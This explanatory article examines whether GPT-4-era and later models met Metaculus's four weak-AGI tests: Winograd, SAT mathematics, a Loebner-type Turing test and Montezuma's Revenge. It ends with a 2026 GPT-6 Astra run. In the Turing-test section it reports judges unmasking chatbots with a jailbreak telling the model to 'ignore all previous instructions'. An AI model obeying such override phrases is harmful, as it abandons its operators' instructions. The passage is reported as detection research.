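# The claim that GPT-4-era models already met Metaculus's criteria for weak AGI

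## The 2020 question and what it requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it, and the forecasting website Metaculus hosts one of the more widely quoted substitutes. Since January 2020, its users have been predicting when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass four tests involving a text conversation, a set of language puzzles, school mathematics and an old video game. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, some people began to argue that models of this kind had already passed the tests, or come so close that the difference no longer mattered. Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the question's wording.

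Metaculus combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* explains that it gives more weight to predictions from forecasters with a good record. For a question about a date, people usually quote the community median, the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Resolution is the site's official decision that a question's conditions were met on a particular date.

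The weak-AGI question, number 3479 on Metaculus, dates from 18 January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set a closing date of 1 January 2200, and about 1,700 people had entered forecasts by late 2025. Metaculus gives only the author's first name, but he is very probably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded the site. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text as of March 2023. In the preamble, Anthony pointed to the spread of expert opinion. Half of the AI researchers in one survey gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. He hoped that forecasters could narrow the range.

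### The four tests

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award |
| Language | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as WinoGrande |
| Mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages |
| Game | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |

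In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a computer and a person and tries to work out which is which. The Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, was an annual Turing test contest for chatbots. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the finals up to 2018 had four judges, four chatbots and four people. In each of four 25-minute rounds, a judge questioned one bot and one person. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers held one more contest in 2019, in a different format without judges, and then ended the competition.

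Anthony's word "reliably" is hard to apply to such a contest. Suppose a program imitates people so well that each judge can only guess. Each judge then has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least two of the four are wrong is 1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16, or about 69%. Even a perfect imitator would therefore miss silver in almost one contest out of three. Anthony didn't specify a pass rate or a number of contests, so readers could require anything from a single good result to a long series of tests.

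Metaculus administrators have since clarified that the test has to be adversarial and the judges reasonably well informed about the field. They inferred this from transcripts of past Loebner contests, which show judges putting Winograd questions to the bots. These requirements make the criterion a good deal harder to meet, because an informed judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it.

Too much ability can also give a machine away. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won the bronze award in 2018, said that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. An ordinary AI assistant has this problem, and it also refuses some requests and explains its rules, so someone would have to adapt it to imitate a person.

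The contest no longer exists, so no organisation is left to award the silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) had five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. The conversation criterion links to a different question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which had 791 forecasters. By December 2024 it had closed to new predictions but had not been resolved.

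The language test is easier to define. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous word, usually a pronoun, whose reference the reader must work out from everyday knowledge. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to use knowledge of objects and containers. Each pronoun has two candidates, so random guessing scores about 50%.

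Anthony accepted any robust test of this type on which people score 90% or more, and gave WinoGrande, a large and harder set of such problems, as an example. He did not say whether a system may first train on practice items from the same set, which matters when comparing a model specially trained for the test with one that has seen only a few examples.

The SAT is an exam that American colleges use in admissions. Anthony put the 75th percentile in mathematics at a score of 600 in 2016, and he asked for an exam from roughly 2015 to 2020. The system gets only pictures of the pages, so it must read the formulas, graphs and diagrams itself, and it cannot skip problems with figures. Anthony described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That overstates how easy this one is, since about three quarters of the students who take the exam score below the 75th percentile.

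In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game, the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms full of traps, ladders and locked doors. Points are rare and come only after a long run of correct moves, so a program that learns by pressing buttons and watching the score gets very little feedback. This made the game a standard challenge for AI researchers. Anthony wrote of the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames per second. His wording suggests game time, counted in frames, rather than the hours a slow system might spend computing between moves. He did not define "learn". A language model may well have been trained on descriptions of the game, and the criterion does not forbid this.

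### One system for all four

A single "unified" system has to meet all the criteria. Anthony's examples of "unified" behaviour were explaining its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd question, or reporting its progress and identifying objects on the screen while it plays a game. He meant the requirement to exclude systems "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one task, not to add a test of introspection.

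This rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to join separate programs with a switch that sends each task to the right one. In 2020 an engineer could have done this with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and Agent57, a program from the AI company DeepMind that played Atari games, but Anthony excluded such assemblies. An exam score from one model and a game result from another can't both count towards the total either.

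It is less clear whether a single neural network trained on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge would qualify, and forecasters have disagreed about it. Such a network would have no separate parts, and it might talk fluently about its play, yet it could be poor at everything else. The definition's wording does not forbid training for the four tests. But Anthony also wrote that he wanted "a single system applicable to many problems", and a network that could do only these four things hardly fits that purpose.

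Scaffolding raises a similar difficulty. This is the software around a model that feeds it images, stores its notes, pauses a game or turns its output into button presses. A language model needs some scaffolding to play an Atari game. But if the scaffolding also plans the route through the rooms, it does part of what the criterion is meant to test, and Anthony did not distinguish between these uses. His examples also leave unclear whether a system's explanations must be accurate. A model could solve a problem one way, describe another, and still appear to satisfy them.

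### The limit on SAT exams in the training data

The mathematics criterion has two versions. The longer one requires that a system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, but allows other collections of mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from the SAT. The shorter version ends after the clause about images of the exam pages and places no limit on training data.

The limit did belong to the weak-AGI question. Transpolitica quoted it among that question's criteria as of June 2022, alongside the criteria for Metaculus's harder AGI question, which has no SAT test. The limit was still in place when GPT-4 appeared. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the forecast, and a reader asked why anyone was still predicting weak AGI when Microsoft had already reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied on 25 March 2023,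 eleven days after the model's release, by pasting in the criteria, including the ten-exam limit. Anyone claiming that spring that GPT-4 met the mathematics criterion therefore had to account for the model's training data as well as its score.

Forecasters were still citing the limit as an obstacle in about 2024, but the shorter version was circulating by March 2026. It is uncertain when the limit was removed, so a claim made between those dates needs checking against both versions.

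The difference is large in practice. A bettor in the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* guessed that all current language models had SAT questions in their training data, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The guess was reasonable for models trained on much of the public internet. An exam result is enough to confirm a pass under the shorter version, but an outsider could rarely have confirmed one under the longer version, because developers seldom publish a full list of what they train on.

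Some quotations of the question, probably older, use the same four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", where the March 2023 text has "AI system". These quotations also include the ten-exam limit, so the limit probably dates from the question's early days. The older label may be one reason people still quote the forecast as a date for AGI without the word "weak".

### How the question resolves

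Metaculus's other question, about the first "general AI" system, requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, and to have the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The remaining criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, are high scores on a wide-ranging set of knowledge questions and on interview-level programming problems. People often confuse the two Metaculus questions. For example, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, lists the two-hour test among the requirements for weak AGI.

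The two questions have slightly different resolution rules. In the March 2023 text, the weak-AGI question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when the developers of an existing system state confidently and credibly that it can meet them. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. For the general-AI question, a vote of this kind is a third way to resolve the question, without a demonstration or a developer's statement.

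The question could thus resolve without a published test run if Metaculus found a developer's statement credible. Without a demonstration or such a statement, a strong suspicion that some model could pass is not enough. Nor is it enough that a company could easily build a version of its chatbot that pretends to be human, if no company has done so.

Both questions resolve to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. If the author and his experts decided in 2027 that a model described in 2025 had met all four criteria, the question would resolve to the 2025 date. The question still being open is therefore only weak evidence that no qualifying system exists. On the natural reading, though, the public description has to cover the capabilities that the criteria call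 for, so a model's launch date does not automatically count. For a language model released in 2023, those capabilities would include playing Montezuma's Revenge.

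## 2023 to early 2026: claims that three of the four tests were passed

People were announcing the arrival of AGI even before GPT-4. The LessWrong post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* argued that AI had overtaken the average person, based partly on an SAT result at the 52nd percentile. Metaculus requires the 75th percentile in mathematics, although the post was not about Metaculus. The post also dismissed the Turing test, arguing that asking an AI to pose as a human is about as hard as asking a human to pose as an alien. One commenter, after hours of talking to ChatGPT, replied that such systems had flashes of human-level performance "along with frequent abject failures".

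After GPT-4 appeared, the argument turned to Metaculus's own criteria. In a March 2023 reply, Grunewald pointed out that the question forecasts a specific list of tests, whatever people take "weak AGI" to mean. Another early commentator agreed that Metaculus had set a higher bar, but considered GPT-4 already a weak, slow and forgetful AGI because it handled short intellectual tasks about as well as an educated teenager. They were fairly confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the first three tests straight away. Another forum user was willing to bet that existing models could match the median person on the Turing test with under $100,000 of extra work.

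These claims were about what someone could build. By early 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, was crediting existing models with passing three of the tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), his post of 14 February credited the Winograd test to GPT-3, the SAT to GPT-4 and the Turing test to GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025. By his count, only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he repeated the list on 10 March, this time citing a post by Stefan Schubert. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, also quotes him as saying that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", presumably meaning that one of them could finish the game.

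These summaries look automated, and they misstate the SAT criterion. Both outlets turn the 75th percentile into a score of 75%, perhaps because 600 out of 800 is 75%. Blockchain.News also puts GPT-4 at the 93rd percentile in mathematics, but that was its result in reading and writing. Mollick may have worded his posts more carefully, but the three claimed passes are specific enough to check.

### GPT-3 and the Winograd test

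OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports GPT-3's scores on two sets of Winograd problems. On the original collection of 273 schemas, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no worked examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. The best of these scores is 245 correct answers, one fewer than needed to reach the 90% Metaculus requires. GPT-3 did much worse on WinoGrande, scoring 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7% in the same three conditions.

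To test GPT-3 on the original schemas, the researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and checked which choice made the rest of the sentence more probable according to the model. They did not pose the schemas as questions. They also found some of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, though this seemed to have little effect on the score.

RoBERTa, an earlier language model, had already exceeded 90% on the original set. It scored 90.1%, according to *Experience and Prediction* (2023), with one more correct answer than GPT-3's best result. But researchers had trained RoBERTa on thousands of similar problems from WinoGrande, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of the field, shows that such training reliably raises scores. GPT-3 was given at most a handful of examples, so its result is more impressive as a sign of general ability, although it was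 still not a pass.

WinoGrande is the harder set and the one Anthony named. *WinoGrande* (2019) reports scores of 94.0% for people and 79.1% for RoBERTa, while two other methods did no better than guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5% when shown five examples, compared with 81.6% for GPT-3.5 and 85.1% for Google's PaLM. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result, since OpenAI estimated that only about 0.9% of the test items were in the training data. GPT-4 still fell 2.5 percentage points short of the threshold.

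GPT-4 still had the highest score among the recent results listed in *WinoWhat* (2025), followed by Google's Gemma 2 27B at 83.7%. The list is only a selection, so another general model could have scored above 90%. Researchers tend to use WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions because the answers to the official test set are private. On those questions, going from 87.5% to 90% takes about 32 more correct answers.

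On the published figures, GPT-3 passed neither set, though it missed the threshold on the easier one by the smallest possible margin. GPT-4 came close to 90% on WinoGrande in 2023, so it would be surprising if the best models of 2026 could not reach it. Someone would still have to run the test, and the credit would go to a later model than GPT-3.

### GPT-4 and the SAT

The claim that GPT-4 passed the SAT test is better supported. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 in mathematics, around the 89th percentile and above the threshold of 600. GPT-4 scored 710 with all questions included, but OpenAI published the lower score it got when questions that had appeared in the training data were left out. GPT-3.5 scored 590, around the 70th percentile, so GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold in these results.

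However, OpenAI did not run the exam from page images alone. It gave GPT-4 the text of each question, embedded a picture where the question had one, and included worked answers from a similar exam in the prompt. A version of GPT-4 that received a meaningless file name in place of each picture still scored 690. Diagrams therefore mattered very little to the result, but whether GPT-4 could read the formulas and layout off the page remains untested. It probably could, at least some of the time, since elsewhere in the report OpenAI shows it solving a French-language university physics problem from an image that includes a diagram.

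The limit on SAT exams in the training data, which was still in force, is a more awkward problem. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen 4 of the 58 mathematics questions during training. Without them, its share of correct answers falls only from 87.9% to 87.0%, so memorised questions don't account for the score. But OpenAI checked for questions from one particular exam, while the limit applies to the number of SAT exams of any kind in the training data. OpenAI didn't publish details of how it assembled that data, though it disclosed that it had included problems from two other mathematics collections, which the limit allowed.

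The choice of exam also affects the difficulty. *GPT takes the SAT* (2024) tested GPT-4 on SAT mathematics sections from different years and found that its score rose steadily from the 2008 baseline, which the paper interpreted as a sign that the exam had become easier. Anthony's range of roughly 2015 to 2020 is therefore probably easier for a machine than an older exam would be.

*Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, answered 47 of 54 questions (87.0%) correctly on an official practice test. The researchers ranked this slightly below GPT-4's 87.5%. Both results are far above failing, but the percentages are not comparable, because GPT-4's is a scaled score of 700 out of 800 rather than a share of correct answers.

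The shorter version of the criterion drops the limit on training data. To meet that version, GPT-4 would only still need to be tested on page images, and few people would expect it to fail. The version in force in 2023 included the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed that GPT-4 passed.

### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

Most of the evidence here comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports the results of a public online game. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) describes a later controlled experiment in which each judge spent five minutes with one partner. Judges judged GPT-4 to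 be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

Judges in those tests never saw a person and a machine side by side. The standard Turing test and the Loebner finals use that comparison, which makes the machine's task harder. Other researchers had found that judges in side-by-side tests of older language models picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025) used this harder format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Across 1,023 games, the median length was eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time (69% among the students and 76% among the online participants).

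That figure depends on a prompt instructing GPT-4.5 to play a 19-year-old who is introverted, likes video games and doesn't know much about the world. The instructions also included leaving out full stops and apostrophes, using some slang and keeping most replies under five words. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. With a prompt that contained only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, GPT-4.5's success rate fell to 36%.

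To win a Loebner silver medal, a model would have to fool at least two of the four judges. If it fools each judge independently with probability p, its chance of doing so is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³. The last column below applies this formula to Jones and Bergen's results.

| System | Games in which the judge chose the machine | Implied chance of silver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% |
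| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 77% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 20% |

The row for ELIZA shows why the last column can't be taken literally. By this calculation, a chatbot from the 1960s would win silver in almost one contest out of four. But no program won silver in almost three decades of contests, even though much better chatbots than ELIZA entered. The rules varied over the years, but the most likely explanation is that Loebner judges were much harder to fool than students and paid volunteers with five minutes each.

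The pseudonymous LessWrong user hold_my_fish had made a similar point in May 2023, in *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*. They called this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, whereas a Winograd set or an SAT paper stays the same whatever the system does. Each judge in a Loebner final had 100 minutes of questioning over four rounds. The contest also had a selection stage with 20 fixed questions and no follow-ups, where hold_my_fish thought a suitably trained GPT-4 would probably look human, but the finals seemed far out of reach.

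Part of the argument rested on experience with an online guessing game, in which an unpractised judge could usually spot the bot with two minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people played what is evidently the same game, and that they identified their partner correctly in only 60% of the games against bots. Since ordinary judges are poor at this, the argument that the Loebner test is difficult has to rest on informed judges and longer sessions.

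Some evidence suggests that the right questions help judges identify the machine. Most judges in the 2025 experiment made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they wrote something strange to see the reaction, or tried a "jailbreak" such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *large language models pass the turing test*, a user who tried the public version described identifying the machine by asking how many words were in the sentence, and then whether the other party was sure. The machine miscounted and stood by its answer, while the person counted correctly and seemed puzzled by the follow-up. A single game is weak evidence, and the user may have been paired with one of the weaker models.

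It is less clear whether knowing about AI is enough. In their 2023 game, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more often, were better at detecting them. In 2025 they found that neither knowledge nor regular chatbot use had a consistent effect on detection. They did not specifically recruit experts, and suggested trying expert judges and longer tests next.

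A developer's safety rules may also reveal that a model is a machine. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in about 2024 that any mainstream model would fail, however capable, because a judge could ask how to make chemical weapons and get a lecture in reply. This is less of a problem for a system prepared for the test, since most people couldn't answer the question either, and the machine only has to decline as a person would. GPT-4.5's persona, a teenager who knows little, suits this well. Still, jailbreaks succeeded in the 2025 experiment, which suggests that a persona does not fully disguise a model.

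Newer work has extended the result without settling the Loebner question. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish judges to be more accurate than American ones, because models train on far less Finnish text. They also mention a test among rock climbers, where the model had the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing, which is the kind of weakness that a well-informed judge can find. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reused the transcripts from the 284-person experiment to test automated judges. It kept only the longer dialogues, for depth, which left 557 pairs, a little over half the number of games that Jones and Bergen had analysed.

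Whether GPT-4.5 passed "the Turing test" thus depends on which test people mean. In the same forum thread, another user pointed out that Turing himself wrote of an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The user who had unmasked the machine conceded the point but still thought the stricter Metaculus test was a more useful sign of AGI. The appeal to Turing is a little loose, because the five minutes come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his definition of the test. The dispute matters little for the weak-AGI question, because Metaculus specified the Loebner type and its administrators asked for informed judges. GPT-4.5's result is strong evidence that a machine can pass as human in a short chat with a layperson, but only indirect evidence about a Loebner final.

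### Three models or one system

The question also requires one unified system, whereas Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, which OpenAI released over almost five years. A trader on Manifold cited the single-system requirement and Montezuma's Revenge as the reason for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025.

The natural reply is that later models can usually do what earlier ones could. GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4, and it would be surprising if it could not score 600 in SAT mathematics. The reply is weaker for Winograd problems, because neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 had a published score of 90% on them.

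A model can also get worse at some tasks between versions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after the additional training that turned it into an assistant, and its share of correct answers in SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The two versions had almost the same average score across all the exams, so the drop is no reason to expect a later model to fail. But a name like "GPT-4" can refer to more than one system. OpenAI took the WinoGrande score from the version without the additional training and the published exam scores from the version with it.

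The persona prompt raises a different doubt, because a model told to sound like an ill-informed teenager could not also explain an SAT problem and would need other instructions for the exam. Jones and Bergen concluded that a pass depending on a prompt still belongs to the model, partly because a developer could train the same behaviour in. Anthony's requirement also supports counting such a pass, since a single model given different instructions for different tasks is not cobbled together from specialised parts.

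The easiest way to answer the unity objection would be to run one recent model on WinoGrande and on scanned SAT papers. The conversation test would take more work, since it requires informed judges, sessions as long as those in the Loebner Prize, and enough repetitions to show that the model passes "reliably".

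## Montezuma's Revenge and the GPT-6 Astra run of September 2026

In early 2026 Mollick still listed the Atari game as the one test that no language model had passed. The first serious candidate appeared that September, when Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, shared a video of OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. Astra paused to think during the run, and Krug himself doubted that it met the question's detailed criteria. His doubt was reasonable because the question requires exploring the rooms within a time limit, and a player can finish levels without doing that.

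### Why the game defeated learning programs

The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a triangle. The player starts at the top and has to reach a room in the bottom left corner. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that getting the first key takes about 70 decisions. The program chooses among 18 actions each time. If only one exact sequence worked, random choices would produce it about once in 10⁸⁸ attempts. Many sequences work, so the actual odds are far better, but a program that relies on chance to find its first reward can still take a very long time.

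The doors add to the difficulty. The level has four keys, and the player needs at least three to finish, two of which must stay unused until the third-to-last room. A program that opens every door it comes to can therefore use up the keys it needs long before it reaches that room. Some rooms are also dark unless the player has found a torch, and touching a skull is fatal.

DQN, a DeepMind program that learned many Atari games from the screen, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) describes how researchers then mostly tried rewarding programs for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward shrinks as a place becomes familiar, so a program may use up part of it at the edge of the explored area, wander off, and never find its way back.

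Go-Explore, a 2019 method, deals with this by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, favouring those it has rarely tried, reloads the game at that point and makes random moves. It adds any new situations to the archive. A second phase then trains a program to follow the best routes reliably. The method beat human performance on the game.

Go-Explore had help that an ordinary player doesn't have. It can jump back to any saved point, and in Carlson's experiments the game always responded the same way to the same buttons. Its archive also used knowledge of this game, such as how many keys the player was holding. Go-Explore can't hold a conversation or solve an SAT problem, so it was never a candidate for weak AGI.

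### How much play 100 hours allows

Metaculus's time limit of 21.6 million frames is tight for a program that learns by trial and error. Carlson ran Go-Explore 50 times alongside TopoExplore, a modified version that prioritizes unexplored areas surrounded by explored ones. Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs, and the median successful run needed 42 million frames. These are game frames, because Carlson equates 15 million program steps with 60 million frames. The median successful run therefore took about 194 hours of play, almost twice the limit.

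| Amount of play | Frames | Hours at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's limit | 21.6 million | 100 |
| Go-Explore, median successful run to the last room | 42 million | 194 |
| TopoExplore, median successful run to the last room | 43 million | 199 |
| TopoExplore, total budget for both phases | 100 million | 463 |
| Lintunen and Machado's program, training budget | 200 million | 926 |

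Go-Explore spent most of its time on the later rooms. It typically reached its fifth room after about a million frames, or four and a half hours. Some of the fastest runs may have reached all 24 rooms within the limit, since the median doesn't rule this out. But the frame count understates how long a player would need, because reloading a saved game uses no frames, while a player would have to walk back. These figures also cover only the exploration phase, before any program has learned to repeat the route.

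Lintunen and Machado's program, Wayfarer, is more general. It discovers its own skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and treats each as a single move when planning. Skills from the first room helped it avoid skulls in rooms it had never seen. In October 2026, a month after Krug's video, it did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the other programs in the comparison, using the same settings for ten difficult Atari games, but after 200 million frames it had still not passed the human reference score. Older programs needed much more play. Carlson puts the training of the Agent57 family at tens of billions of frames, and ten billion frames is more than five years of non-stop play.

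### What GPT-4o and Operator could do

The most direct evidence on a GPT-4-era model comes from *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025), which tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games with rare rewards. For each move, the researchers showed the model four frames, spaced out to make movement visible, and asked which available action it would take to beat the game. They used the same prompt for every game and did not explain any of them.

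GPT-4o scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow, a specialised learning program, also scored 0 after 250,000 steps of training, then 50 after 2.5 million and 544 after 25 million. The human score was 4,753.

GPT-4o understood its task and correctly named goals such as retrieving the key, but it could not manage the timing and momentum that the moves required. Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". The gap was much smaller in Freeway, where the player mostly moves up across a road. GPT-4o scored 21 in that game, compared with 29.6 for people.

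Slow thinking probably doesn't explain the failure. The emulator researchers normally use for Atari games advances only when the program sends an action, so a model has unlimited time for each move. A fairer objection is that GPT-4o saw only the last few frames and got no practice, whereas Metaculus allows 100 hours. With notes and repeated attempts, it might have reached the first key. Still, a score of zero is very far from exploring 24 rooms, and it makes the claim that GPT-4-era models had met all four criteria very hard to defend.

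koratkar (2025), a pseudonymous blogger, came to a more generous conclusion after testing Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, that January. The test used a simplified platform game, which koratkar had made with another language model and adapted to Operator's poor eyesight. Operator worked out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. It then got stuck on a ladder because it could not see itself moving up, and finished only after koratkar told it to keep pressing the button.

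In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, koratkar argued that this satisfied the Montezuma's Revenge criterion "per its original intention", while accepting that the real game's graphics and controls were far beyond Operator. He or she treated Operator's poor vision as an incidental handicap that a better model would soon overcome. That was a reasonable prediction, and the Astra run supports it. But Operator did not meet Anthony's criterion in 2025, because the system must play the actual game from the screen. A person had also supplied the decisive hint.

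### Does the Astra run meet the criterion?

Playing through three levels of the real game is a huge advance on a score of zero. The clearest gap between the run and the criterion is the number of rooms visited. Lintunen and Machado point out that a player can finish level one after visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. A good player has good reason to skip the other nine, so Astra may have explored less of the level if it took an efficient route. Levels two and three don't make up for this unless Metaculus is willing to add up rooms across levels. This is easy to check by counting the rooms in a complete recording. If some are missing, someone could ask Astra to visit them, and it would be surprising if a model that can finish three levels couldn't do so.

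The time limit is less of a problem. If it refers to game time, as Anthony's wording suggests, Astra's pauses don't count toward it, and a competent player should need far less than 100 hours for three levels. Practice has to count too, so if Astra had made earlier attempts and kept notes from them, the total should include the frames from those attempts.

If elapsed time counted instead, the limit could matter a good deal. In another run that September, a user called CozyBlaze had Astra play the puzzle game Portal from start to finish. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the game froze whenever the model needed to think, and that about two hours of play took roughly 24 hours. At that rate, 100 hours of elapsed time would allow only a little over eight hours of play.

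It is harder to say whether Astra "learned" the game. People have published maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and Astra very likely saw some of them in training. A program like Go-Explore has to find the keys by trial and error, but a model that remembers a walkthrough may only need to follow it, which makes the game much less of a test of exploration.

Another Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), is about learning the game in under 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. In November 2025, its 62 forecasters put the date at 29 April 2026. Learning the game that quickly would be remarkable for a program starting from nothing, since Go-Explore needs hours to find five rooms. But a model that has already learned the map might mainly need accurate control.

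The criterion doesn't forbid prior knowledge, and a person who reads a walkthrough before playing has also learned the game in the ordinary sense. The limit on SAT exams suggests that Anthony knew how to restrict training data, but he set no such limit for the game. To test whether the model can explore, someone could rearrange the rooms and repeat the run.

It also should not matter much that the evidence is a user's video, since the demonstration doesn't have to come from the developer. But a judge would want to know things the video leaves out, including how many attempts failed and what information the model received besides the picture. In Carlson's results, for example, Go-Explore failed to reach the last room in 38% of runs, which a video of one successful run would not have shown. The criterion doesn't require a particular success rate for the game, so one good run could be enough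 if its full history fits within the time limit.

Anthony's question was still open on 30 October 2025. Its status after that date is less certain, but Metaculus does not appear to have ruled on the Astra run. Any panel that settled a dispute about the run would also have to consider the other three tests.

### What the scaffolding is allowed to do

Defenders of runs like Krug's see the scaffolding as the model's eyes and hands, and koratkar compared such aids to prosthetics. On this view, it would be odd to say that a system cannot play a game just because its makers did not build it to respond 60 times a second.

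Pausing is the easiest aid to defend, because the usual research emulator waits for every program in the same way. A judge who rejected Astra for pausing would also have to reject the specialised programs that made this game a standard test. Pausing does make the game easier, since the player can calculate a jump over a skull instead of relying on reflexes, and the original Atari console had no pause button. But GPT-4o's score suggests that pausing is not enough by itself.

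The Portal setup may have given the model extra information. Notebookcheck lists only the model, a modified pause tool and a software connection for the button presses, but tbreak reports that the setup also gave Astra the player's coordinates. If a Montezuma's Revenge run did this, it would break the requirement to play from the screen, because the model would no longer have to find its own character in the picture. Finding the character can be difficult. In Venture, another game that Sasso and colleagues used, GPT-4o failed to recognise the small pink square that represented the player. They also cite research in which language models planned much better when given a written description of an Atari game instead of the picture.

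Memory falls somewhere in between, and the best evidence on how much it matters comes from ARC-AGI-3. This is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, run by the organisation ARC Prize, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

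The two best scores come from different settings for how long the model thinks, but the gap is still large when the setting is the same. Changing the harness raises the score from 54.8% to 99.9% at the "high" setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at "low". The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of thinking did.

Sceptics can rightly use this result to argue that a score belongs to a model and its harness together, so "Astra passed" is incomplete without a description of the software. The same applies to Krug's run. Yet the better harness gave Astra no information about the games. It only kept the model from losing its own reasoning, and a person would also do badly if they forgot most of their thoughts after every move. The result is a good reason to accept memory aids, but not harnesses that contribute facts or plans of their own.

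ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested had no such help. Who wrote the tools seems to matter for the weak-AGI question. A route planner that a person built for Montezuma's Revenge is the kind of specialised part that Anthony wanted to exclude. If Astra writes one for itself while playing, the planner is arguably a product of its general ability, although the question's wording doesn't settle this.

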